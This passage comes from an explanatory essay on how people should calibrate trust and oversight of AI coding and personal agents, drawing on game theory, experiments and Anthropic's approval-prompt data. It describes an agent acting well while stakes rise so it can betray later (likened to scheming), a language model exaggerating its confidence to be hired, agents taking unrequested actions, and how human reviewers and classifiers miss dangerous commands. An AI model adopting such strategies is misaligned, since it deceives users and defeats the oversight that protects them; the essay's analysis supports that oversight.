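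She can collect the record while using the 15-minute check that catches 89 percent of failures. If the agent succeeds 99 times in 100, checking adds an average of 9.7 minutes per job compared with full autonomy, or about five hours over 32 jobs. If it succeeds only 80 times in 100, checking saves her an average of 92 minutes per job. Spending five hours to find out how reliable the agent is seems reasonable.

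### When more is at stake

The developer can collect clean runs with even less risk on a copy of her database, where a failure takes an hour to repair. But those runs justify giving the agent access to the live database only if it would behave the same way there.

Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her agent works perfectly on copies but always fails on the live system. A good agent would also run cleanly on copies, so neither 302 clean runs nor 3,000 would change the 5 percent. If a live failure loses her a hundred hours, she needs p to be above 0.990, but runs on copies can never raise her estimate above 0.95. Giving the agent live access would lose her at least 243 minutes per job on average.

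The difference may have an innocent cause, since a live system can contain something that the copy lacks, such as the misplaced state file that led to the deletion in Grigorev's case. More worryingly, the agent may behave well on small jobs in order to get larger ones.

Economists have studied this strategy in people since at least the early 1980s. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added a little uncertainty about players' payoffs to a game to examine why players try to acquire a reputation early on. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. That person can demonstrate reliability only through actions, so even someone with bad intentions may gain by being useful for a while and then exploiting the reputation. In one of Sobel's examples, a lender who does not know whether a borrower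 is a friend or an enemy begins with a small loan and gradually increases the amount.

In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other and set the stakes together. They start small, and the stakes rise faster than they would if only one partner were uncertain. *Starting Small and Commitment* adds that trustworthy partners can establish cooperation by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

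However, the stakes must not rise too quickly. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, show why using a model in which a manager sets the stakes each round and a worker then cooperates or betrays the manager. Suppose each unit of stakes gives both of them 1 per round while the worker cooperates. Betrayal ends the relationship and gives the worker t per unit of stakes, and only the worker knows t. A payoff one round later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now.

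If the stakes are a in this round and a′ in the next, betraying now pays the worker at. Cooperating now and betraying next time pays a + δa′t. The worker therefore prefers to betray now only if

- a′/a < (t − 1)/(δt)

In one of Hua and Watson's examples, δ is 0.905, and a worker whose t is above about 10.5 will eventually betray. These bad workers have values of t from 11.5 to 30. By the formula, the most tempted of them betrays now only if the stakes are about to rise by less than 6.8 percent, and the least tempted only if the rise is less than 0.9 percent. If the stakes rise by more than 10.5 percent per round, every bad worker waits, and the manager learns nothing about them from a clean record.

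The manager must also be able to keep to a slow schedule for raising the stakes. Suppose all the bad workers would betray in the first round if they expected the stakes to rise slowly. A worwho cooperated in that round would then have proved to be good, and the manager would want to raise the stakes to the maximum at once. A bad worker who foresaw this would cooperate in the first round too. Hua and Watson therefore look for arrangements that the manager would never want to rewrite partway through. The stakes start small and rise gradually, and the most tempted workers betray first. Such arrangements can work even if good workers are rare, whereas a manager who could choose only between no trust and full trust might have to choose no trust.

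People do use this strategy in experiments. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let players divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Hua and Watson report that the players put less at stake in the first round to help them cooperate. Hua and Watson also cite an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which people who had good reason to be wary of each other built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

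Slow promotion exposes bad intentions by exploiting impatience, so it may not work on an AI agent. A dishonest employee may want the money this year, but a program has no obvious reason to prefer an early gain to a later one. If it has no such preference (δ = 1), an agent that plans to betray its user will wait for as long as the stakes are still rising. This doesn't show that any current agent plans this way. A developer worried about the possibility could make her test jobs hard to distinguish from real ones, so that good behaviour in the tests is better evidence of how the agent will behave on the live system. She could also keep backups where the agent cannot reach them, which would limit her loss even if it behaved well in the tests and badly afterwards.

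### Checking less often as trust grows

Once the developer has a good record to rely on, she can keep checking some jobs and let others through. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduced monitoring of a partner. An experimenter can then measure trust by observing how often someone pays to check, rather than by relying on feelings or on cooperation itself.

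Perret and colleagues studied a population of players who meet in repeated two-player games and tend to copy whoever earns more. Each player can cooperate or defect in every round, and finding out what the partner did has a cost. The players use five strategies:

- **Always cooperate** and **always defect** never check.
- **Tit-for-tat** checks every round and copies the partner's last move.
- **The trusting cooperator** begins with tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, this player cooperates and checks only one round in four on average. After finding a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
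- **The trust exploiter** cooperates until it has earned trust, then always defects.

In a 50-round game with a faithful partner, the trusting cooperator makes about 15 checks, while tit-for-tat makes 50. With a trust exploiter, an average of four defections occur before the trusting cooperator detects them. If it checked only one round in 25, the average would be about 21.

Despite the exploiters, the trusting cooperator was the most successful strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is tempting, when checking deducted a moderate amount from the checker's payoff. Adding the two trust-based strategies to the population increased cooperation at every deduction tested, although defectors became the largest group when the deduction was large. In games where players mainly need to coordinate, trusting cooperators were also common but made little difference, because players who always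 cooperate could do just as well without checking.

That changed when players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Tit-for-tat responds to an accidental defection by defecting, and two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating for many rounds. The trusting cooperator often doesn't notice the accident, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped most when players made mistakes in about 2 or 3 percent of their moves. If an agent's record is otherwise good enough, a developer who withdraws all its autonomy after one slip makes a mistake similar to tit-for-tat's.

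How much a missed defection matters depends on the stakes. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) studied an earlier version of this model in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* and found that trust did best over many rounds and at intermediate stakes. That makes sense because checking is hardly worth doing when little is at stake, and when a lot is at stake, the burden of constant checking is small compared with the risk. Occasional checks could suit an agent that buys office supplies, since its owner can tolerate discovering a bias after four overpriced purchases. They are unsuitable for an agent that can erase a database, because its first failure may do serious damage.

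Unlike a developer, the model's players also cannot vary how often they check or regain trust once they have lost it. Perret and colleagues compare the trust exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues others once oversight relaxes, behavior that AI safety researchers call scheming. They suggest calibrating the model to experiments on AI control, with the checking cost representing the cost of an audit.

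Some evidence suggests that people follow a similar rule. In a repeated trust game that Perret and colleagues cite, investors had to pay to learn what their partner had done. They checked less than when the information was free, and less in later rounds than in earlier ones.

### Who pays for the checking

A user's checks can also protect other users, because a company that loses customers over unsafe AI has a reason to make it safer. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this with populations of users and AI companies. Each user follows one of three strategies: always adopt a company's AI, never adopt it, or check it and respond to what they find. Some users who check do so less often after several good rounds, and others after several bad ones. Companies make either safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI, which brings a fine when someone adopts it.

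Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes:

- **Unsafe AI that nobody uses.** This is stable whenever unsafe AI leaves users worse off than having none.
- **Unsafe AI that everybody uses.** This is stable if unsafe AI is still better than none and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety.
- **Safe AI that everybody uses.** This is stable if the fine is larger than the cost of safety.

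If unsafe AI harms users and the fine is large, the outcome with no users and the outcome with safe AI are both stable. Raising the fine may therefore not be enough to win back users who have given up on AI, because a company without customers gains nothing by paying for safety.

With the payoffs used in their simulations, users who check can make safe AI more profitable even when the fine alone is too small to do so. In each of ten rounds, a user gains 4 from safe AI and loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. A company earns 4 from each user who adopts its product. Making the product safe costs the company 0.5, while the fine for unsafe AI is 0.1. The company therefore earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks if its AI is unsafe, and 3.5 if it is safe. A user who checks leaves after one bad round, so an unsafe company averages only 0.39 per round from that user. If every user is willing to try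 the product, safe AI is more profitable as long as at least 11.4 percent of them check.

Each user would rather leave the checking to somebody else. Checking avoids 0.72 of harm per round when a company is unsafe, so checking every round beats adopting blindly only if the share of unsafe companies is larger than the cost of a check divided by 0.72. At a cost of 0.1, more than 14 percent of companies must be unsafe for checking to be worthwhile. At 0.5, the share must be above 69 percent, and at 1, checking every round is never worthwhile.

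These thresholds help explain the simulation results. When the cost of checking was low, companies quickly became safe despite the small fine. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once most companies were safe, companies then cut corners, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, companies exploited users who did not check, and adoption collapsed. Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulators should keep the cost of checking low as well as punish unsafe development.

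Their model is more favorable to users than the game with trust exploiters. Each company in it is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so one accurate check is enough to show which. Real companies can replace the AI model behind an agent at any time, and a user's record of the old model may then be of little use in judging the new one.

### An agent that reports its own confidence

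A user could learn faster if the agent told her which jobs it was likely to fail. Arghal and colleagues ask whether their software engineer could believe an agent that is paid even when it fails. Each task is easy or hard for the agent, which knows its own chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The engineer is unsure how able the agent is and whether it is honest or "strategic", meaning it reports whatever earns it the most fees. She sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

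They show that strategic agents will not all report honestly over two rounds. Suppose the engineer believed that every high report was true. She would then blame any failure on bad luck, so an agent could report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Strategic agents would do this, so her belief could not be correct.

How often a strategic agent exaggerates depends on how secure its reputation is. If the engineer would still trust it after a failure, it exaggerates on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it exaggerates on every hard task only when the current fee is worth more to it than the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. Otherwise it exaggerates some of the time, and more often the more she trusts it. A good record can therefore make an agent's reports less reliable just when the engineer is inclined to check them less closely.

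Arghal and colleagues also had a language model play the agent, and gave the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and on 56 percent of tasks that it would probably fail. It exaggerated more when the user trusted it more, as the theory predicts. In cases where a purely strategic agent would always exaggerate, the model did so only 72 percent of the time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

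The model had to estimate its own chance of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. The table compares the confidence it reported when asked directly with the confidence it reported as a player in the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence on correct answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
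| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

These tests simulated users with formulas, and the model exaggerated in a game that rewarded it for being hired. An ordinary coding agent does not collect fees, but Arghal and colleagues point out that training on human feedback can also unintentionally encourage manipulative behaviour.

They estimate that a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71 percent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the model exaggerated, because she could discount its high reports but couldn't tell which ones were true. If every agent were strategic, a user who took reports at face value would be better off using AI only if more than 64 percent of the agents were highly able.

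Paying only for successful work would reduce the incentive to exaggerate but not remove it. Suppose a hard task has a 15 percent chance of success and the fee is $10. An agent paid only on success still expects to earn $1.50 if it gets the job, and nothing if it admits that it will probably fail. Exaggerating to get a single job would become unprofitable only if the agent also had to pay a penalty of more than $1.76 for failure. A user who can't impose such terms should base permissions on completed jobs instead of the agent's stated confidence.

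### How people learn from experience

All these calculations assume that people learn from a trustee's record, and in general they do. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that the rate at which partners returned money affected learning far more than any other factor. Prior information about a partner's morality could also change how much people learned. In studies that compared partners from inside and outside the participant's own group, people learned from the behaviour of both.

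People may respond to experience with an AI differently than to the same experience with a person. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners. The experimenters presented some partners as human and others as AI, but a program decided at random whether each one returned the money, with a fixed probability of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Participants invested about equally in both kinds of partner at first. As the game went on, they invested more often in the partners presented as AI and were less likely to stop investing after one of them kept the money.

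Tan and colleagues used a learning model in which a person revises an estimate after each round:

- new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the partner returns the money and 0 if not. After a failure, a learning rate of 0.3 would lower an estimate of 0.60 to 0.42, and a learning rate of 0.2 would lower it to 0.48. Participants had a lower learning rate after failures by an AI than after failures by a human, but the rates did not differ significantly after successes.

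This seems to contradict the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, perhaps because the failures are of different kinds. A bad forecast shows that an algorithm is less competent than people thought, while a partner who keeps the money has treated them unfairly, and people may take unfairness less personally when it comes from a machine. Schniter and colleagues' finding that people felt less anger toward robots fits this explanation.

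Such patience is useful when a good agent has an unlucky run, but participants were also patient with bad agents. Their investment in human partners fell more steeply when the partner returned money less often. With AI partners, the return rate had no significant effect on how investment changed over time. Participants' choices also looked more random when they played with an AI, so some of the apparent patience may have been experimentation.

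*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* directly compared people's learning with Bayes' rule. In its experiment, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. After seeing how it performed, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

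People who revise their estimates too little after each run can take much longer to trust a reliable agent. The Bayesian who begins with one imagined success and one imagined failure needs ten clean runs to raise her estimate above 10/11. If she moved only half as far after each run, she would need 67 clean runs. She would also be slow to notice that a trusted agent had become worse. Participants made only 30 decisions each, so the experiment does not show whether people learn at the same pace over months of daily use.

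Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat this as irrational, since they assume a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because an AI that is good at one task may well be better than average at another. But a developer can easily carry over too much confidence. Three hundred clean runs at correcting documentation are weak evidence of how well an agent will handle database changes, so she should keep a separate count for each kind of job and restart the counts when the company replaces her agent's model.

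## What well-calibrated trust in an agent means

A developer who counts an agent's successes separately for each kind of job is trying to match the autonomy she grants to what the agent can do. Researchers call this match calibration. To judge it, an observer needs to know how much autonomy she has granted, the threshold for that task, and the agent's true chance of success, p. She overtrusts the agent if she grants more autonomy than p and the stakes justify, and undertrusts it if she grants less.

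A developer stands to gain one hour if the agent succeeds and lose ten if a failure goes uncaught, and her 15-minute check catches 89 percent of failures. Checking is her best option when p, the agent's probability of success, is between 0.643 and 0.972. If p is 0.80, full autonomy loses her 91.8 minutes per job compared with checking, while doing the job by hand loses her only 19.8. If p is 0.95, full autonomy loses her 11.7 minutes and doing the job by hand loses her 38.7, so undertrust loses her more time than overtrust.

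### From calibrated to warranted trust

The idea of calibration comes from research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, describes calibration as how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

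Lee and See also describe ways in which trust can be too coarse:

- With poor resolution, trust barely changes even when capability changes a lot.
- With low functional specificity, a person trusts the whole system equally, although some of its functions work better than others.
- With low temporal specificity, trust does not follow changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

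None of these comparisons includes the stakes. A developer who correctly believes that her agent succeeds 92 times in 100 has calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense. She would still be wrong to give it full autonomy over a live database if a failure there would lose her a hundred hours, because the success rate she should require is then 0.990.

Trust can also match an agent's capabilities by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) calls trust warranted only if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. In the paper's example of unwarranted trust, a user believes an AI's predictions because its interface is polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together because both need a large budget, so this user may often be right. But the user would trust a worse model just as much if the company put it behind the same interface.

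This suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, make the AI better or worse, and measure their trust again. Tan and colleagues' participants would have done badly on it, because how often an AI partner returned the money did not significantly affect how their investment in it changed. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people who were generally inclined to trust automation gave the AI higher estimates before they had seen it do anything, so that part of their trust did not depend on its performance.

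Irlenbusch builds on this work and treats trust in AI as "calibrated reliance". In his survey, under-reliance means rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well, so he judges people by the evidence they had. A developer who refuses a new agent with no track record makes no error by this standard, even if the agent turns out to be excellent. We can use the true p to measure how much she lost, but we need to look at the evidence she had to judge whether she should have known better.

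### The right average and the wrong jobs

Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Five are corrections to documentation, which her agent always does well, and five are database changes, which it always gets wrong. Each success saves her an hour and each failure loses her ten. She has no way to check the work.

| What she delegates | Share of jobs delegated | Correct decisions | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
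| Documentation only | 50% | 10 of 10 | +5 hours |
| Nothing | 0% | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Everything | 100% | 5 of 10 | −45 hours |
| Database changes only | 50% | 0 of 10 | −50 hours |

If she delegates only the database changes, she delegates the right share of her jobs but makes the wrong decision about each one. Her average estimate of p may also be correct. If she believes that the agent always fails at documentation and always succeeds at database changes, her estimates average 50 percent, which is the agent's true success rate. She would do much better to delegate nothing, even though that is the wrong share.

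Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems for people who receive advice from an AI. Let B be the payoff a person actually gets, and R the best payoff anyone could get from the same information. Let Rᵐ be the best payoff for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person did, but in the most suitable cases. The shortfall, R − B, then has two parts:

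- reliance loss, R − Rᵐ, from following the AI too often or too seldom,
- discrimination loss, Rᵐ − B, from following it in the wrong cases.

If the developer delegates only database changes, she has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 55 hours. If she delegates nothing, she has a reliance loss of 5 hours and no discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on an AI's advice when answering law-school admission questions. People did follow the AI more often than was best, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues estimated the best possible payoff from the experiment's own data, which overstates it, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

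A simpler measure scores each case by its result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an AI agent for simulated tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. They scored a point for trusting a correct result or distrusting a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. The developer who delegates only database changes would score zero, which would show that her trust is poorly calibrated.

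But the measure scores each decision by its outcome. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and delegating is worthwhile above a success rate of 90.9%. A developer who can't predict the failures is right to delegate every time, yet she loses a point on the 5% of tasks where the agent fails. The measure also gives equal weight to delegating a task the agent fails and withholding one it would have completed, although a failure loses her ten times what a success gains.

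### Why use and refusal prove little

Heavy use of an agent does not show that people overtrust it. A developer who lets an agent run freely on a copy of her database risks little, while one who refuses the same agent access to live data may be right if a failure would set her back a hundred hours. Someone who saw only their settings might think the first reckless and the second timid, without knowing what either stood to lose.

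People who trust machines are not necessarily inattentive. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure complacency about automation. When the machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high for complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low.

People's stated trust is also an unreliable guide to their behavior. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes people who report trusting an AI system but do not use it. In a study it describes, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgments about as much after advice from either.

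People can refuse to delegate for reasons unrelated to p. Irlenbusch mentions principled objections based on dignity or personal agency, and some people simply value control. Suppose a developer's wish to decide for herself raises her threshold for delegating to 0.955. She can correctly estimate that an agent succeeds 94 times in 100 and still refuse to delegate to it.

Approval records are no better as evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, points out that a record of accept and reject decisions cannot show whether an approval was careful or a rubber stamp. An employer could check by adding some commands known to be harmful and some known to be safe to those a developer reviews. If she approves both kinds equally often, her approval is not evidence that a command is safe.

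An observer who fully knows the stakes and the developer's reasons may still not know p. Suppose a failure would lose her 1,000 times what a success gains, so she can tolerate about one failure in 1,000 jobs. One agent fails once in 500 jobs on average and another once in 2,000. The worse agent still has a 55 percent chance of completing 300 jobs without a failure, and the better one has an 86 percent chance. If she initially thought she was equally likely to have either agent, 300 jobs without a failure would make her only 61 percent sure that she has the better one, so nobody could yet tell whether giving her agent full autonomy is overtrust.

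Artificial tests can supply more runs, but Jacovi and colleagues stress that a test supports trust only if its cases resemble those the AI will meet in use. The developer may therefore do better to reduce the possible loss than to estimate p to three decimal places.

### Trust and control in two experiments

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports how much control 56 engineering students in Milan said they would give an AI. Each student answered questions about the order of events in seven short videos, then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI. After seeing each AI answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 4 and said how they would handle a similar task in future.

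Students said they would use the AI but verify its output in 58.7 percent of the 392 choices, reject it in 29.1 percent and delegate fully in 12.2 percent. When they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they still kept control 79.3 percent of the time, mostly by verifying. Even at the highest rating, they chose to verify in 37 of 64 cases. This need not mean they trusted the AI too little, since the developer with the strong check should also keep checking an agent that she believes succeeds 95 percent of the time.

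Trust still made a large difference. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Students in groups that saw deliberately wrong answers were less willing to delegate than other students with the same level of trust. This suggests that their choices responded to the AI's quality, although the groups were small.

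However, the students' choices were hypothetical and verifying took no effort, so they may check less in practice. The AI also only answered questions rather than taking actions as an agent does.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each gave the same five tasks, in the same order, to OpenClaw, a real open-source agent that can send messages and change files. They then rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

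| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers considered the assignment the highest-stakes task, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. The agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting, but the email went to another person and nobody could take it back. The researchers conclude that students withdrew their trust because the action was irreversible and visible to outsiders, rather than because of high stakes alone.

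The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. The email and the assignment differed in several ways, and every student did the tasks in the same order. Students also thought the agent did the email least well, which could explain some of the lost trust. This is less likely to explain the demand for approval, because all 20 students complained that the agent sent the email without asking, even though most considered the text adequate or good.

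The paper calls this reaction delegation regret, meaning that people accept the result but regret letting the agent act. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a review. In the threshold formula, regret after a success looks like the loss of d, the value of deciding for oneself, but it may also be a sound judgment about risk. A student who hadn't read the email didn't know whether it was good when the agent sent it, and a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

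### What improves calibration

An intervention improves calibration if it makes people rely more on good agents and less on bad ones. If it increases reliance on both, it only raises trust. Irlenbusch's survey suggests that information about performance is the most useful kind. In forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues, algorithm aversion declined as people gained experience and learned how well the algorithm performed in comparison.

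Feedback has limits, though. Germann and Merkle found that investors struggled to tell an algorithm's skill from luck. Diecidue and colleagues found that people did not distinguish enough between machine predictions with different chances of being right, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's terms.

Performance figures can also help people judge when to rely on an AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Telling them the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap explaining its predictions.

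Explanations have a weaker record. Schmidt and colleagues found that highlighting the keywords behind an AI's verdicts on film reviews could reduce trust when its logic looked odd to people. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so they seem mainly to have made people agree with it. Chiatti and colleagues let some students inspect and edit a graph of the events behind the AI's answer. These students were more willing to delegate, but their choices matched their trust no better than the other students' did.

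In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge from a language model's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. Participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, so that they expressed doubt when confidence was low. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

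These were older models, including GPT-3.5, but the method could work with newer ones if their internal confidence is informative. Reading that confidence directly is probably safer than asking the agent for it, since the model in Arghal and colleagues' game exaggerated when doing so got it hired.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may be needed for honesty's sake, and it can change their behaviour, but it doesn't help them judge whether to rely on the AI. Xu and colleagues found in a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform that drivers' response rates fell by 11 percent when a voice chatbot said at the start of a call that it was an AI. By contrast, Leib and colleagues found that people followed advice to act dishonestly about equally often whether or not they knew it came from an AI.

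Humanlike cues are the clearest case of an intervention that can raise trust and nothing else. Xu and colleagues found that giving a chatbot vocal fillers, the small hesitations of speech, could soften drivers' reaction to learning that it was an AI. The fillers made the chatbot seem more like a person but gave drivers no evidence that it was more reliable.

Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, found that this reduces over-reliance but that people rate such designs as less useful. Users of the system in that study rated it as easy to use, and a substantial minority were prepared to trust its output unchecked. A company that judges its agent by customer satisfaction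 may therefore remove cognitive forcing, even though it helps protect customers from over-reliance.

People may object less to pauses that come only where they want them. Fifteen of the 20 students who used OpenClaw asked for better previews before it acts, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. They wanted it to ask before sending an email, but cared much less whether it asked before searching a folder.

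## How much autonomy people give agents in practice

The students who tried OpenClaw used it for only five tasks. Companies that sell AI agents can see how people use them over months of ordinary work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of that data. Most of it concerns software developers, who were the first to adopt agents.

### Autonomy grows with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40 percent.

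Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic defines a turn as the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. It attributes the difference to users shifting from approving each step to watching the agent work. Someone who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a command instead.

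Experienced users may interrupt agents more often because they are more vigilant, but interruptions are a weak measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance, and they still left about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

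The figures may also exaggerate how much any one person changes. The sample included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad experience with it had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

The median turn length in the study was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled.

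Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It has three pieces of evidence:

- The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so capability was probably not the only limit.
- METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. The cutoff for the longest turns was only about 42 minutes.
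- Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The comparison with METR's estimate mixes two kinds of time, as Anthropic acknowledges. The five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that finished a five-hour job in 20 minutes would look underused on this measure. Many turns may also be short because people ask for small things.

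A bigger problem is that a model counts as able to "handle" a task if it succeeds 50 percent of the time. That is far below the 90.9 percent that the developer needs when she risks ten hours to save one, so the tasks on which an agent is reliable enough for her are presumably much shorter than five hours. METR's tests also had no real consequences. A sensible trustor would therefore leave some of the gap between what agents can do and what people let them do.

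The staff data are better evidence, since people intervened less and got better results. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The agent may also have improved over those months, so the staff may not have been too cautious at the start.

The study also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, so the possible losses were usually limited. Claude made these classifications too, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

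### What people catch when they approve each action

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 percent.

Approval records alone cannot show whether users review commands carefully, since someone who judges every command correctly will still approve 97 percent of them if 97 percent are harmless. Approving a plan also differs from approving a command, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a better one.

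To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

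| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. Combining the two would have helped little, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If the developer's 15-minute check caught commands at the testers' rate, it would never be worth making, though clicking through a prompt takes only seconds.

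Testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

People probably do better at work than they did in the experiment. The testers had no stake in the code, whereas a developer who approves a bad command may lose her own database. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but noted that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, and said he would rather run agents where they cannot reach anything valuable.

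Auto mode also did worse on real mistakes in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some dangerous commands in their own work. Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

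### Independent evidence on approvals

People did much better in a smaller experiment without company funding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

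| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
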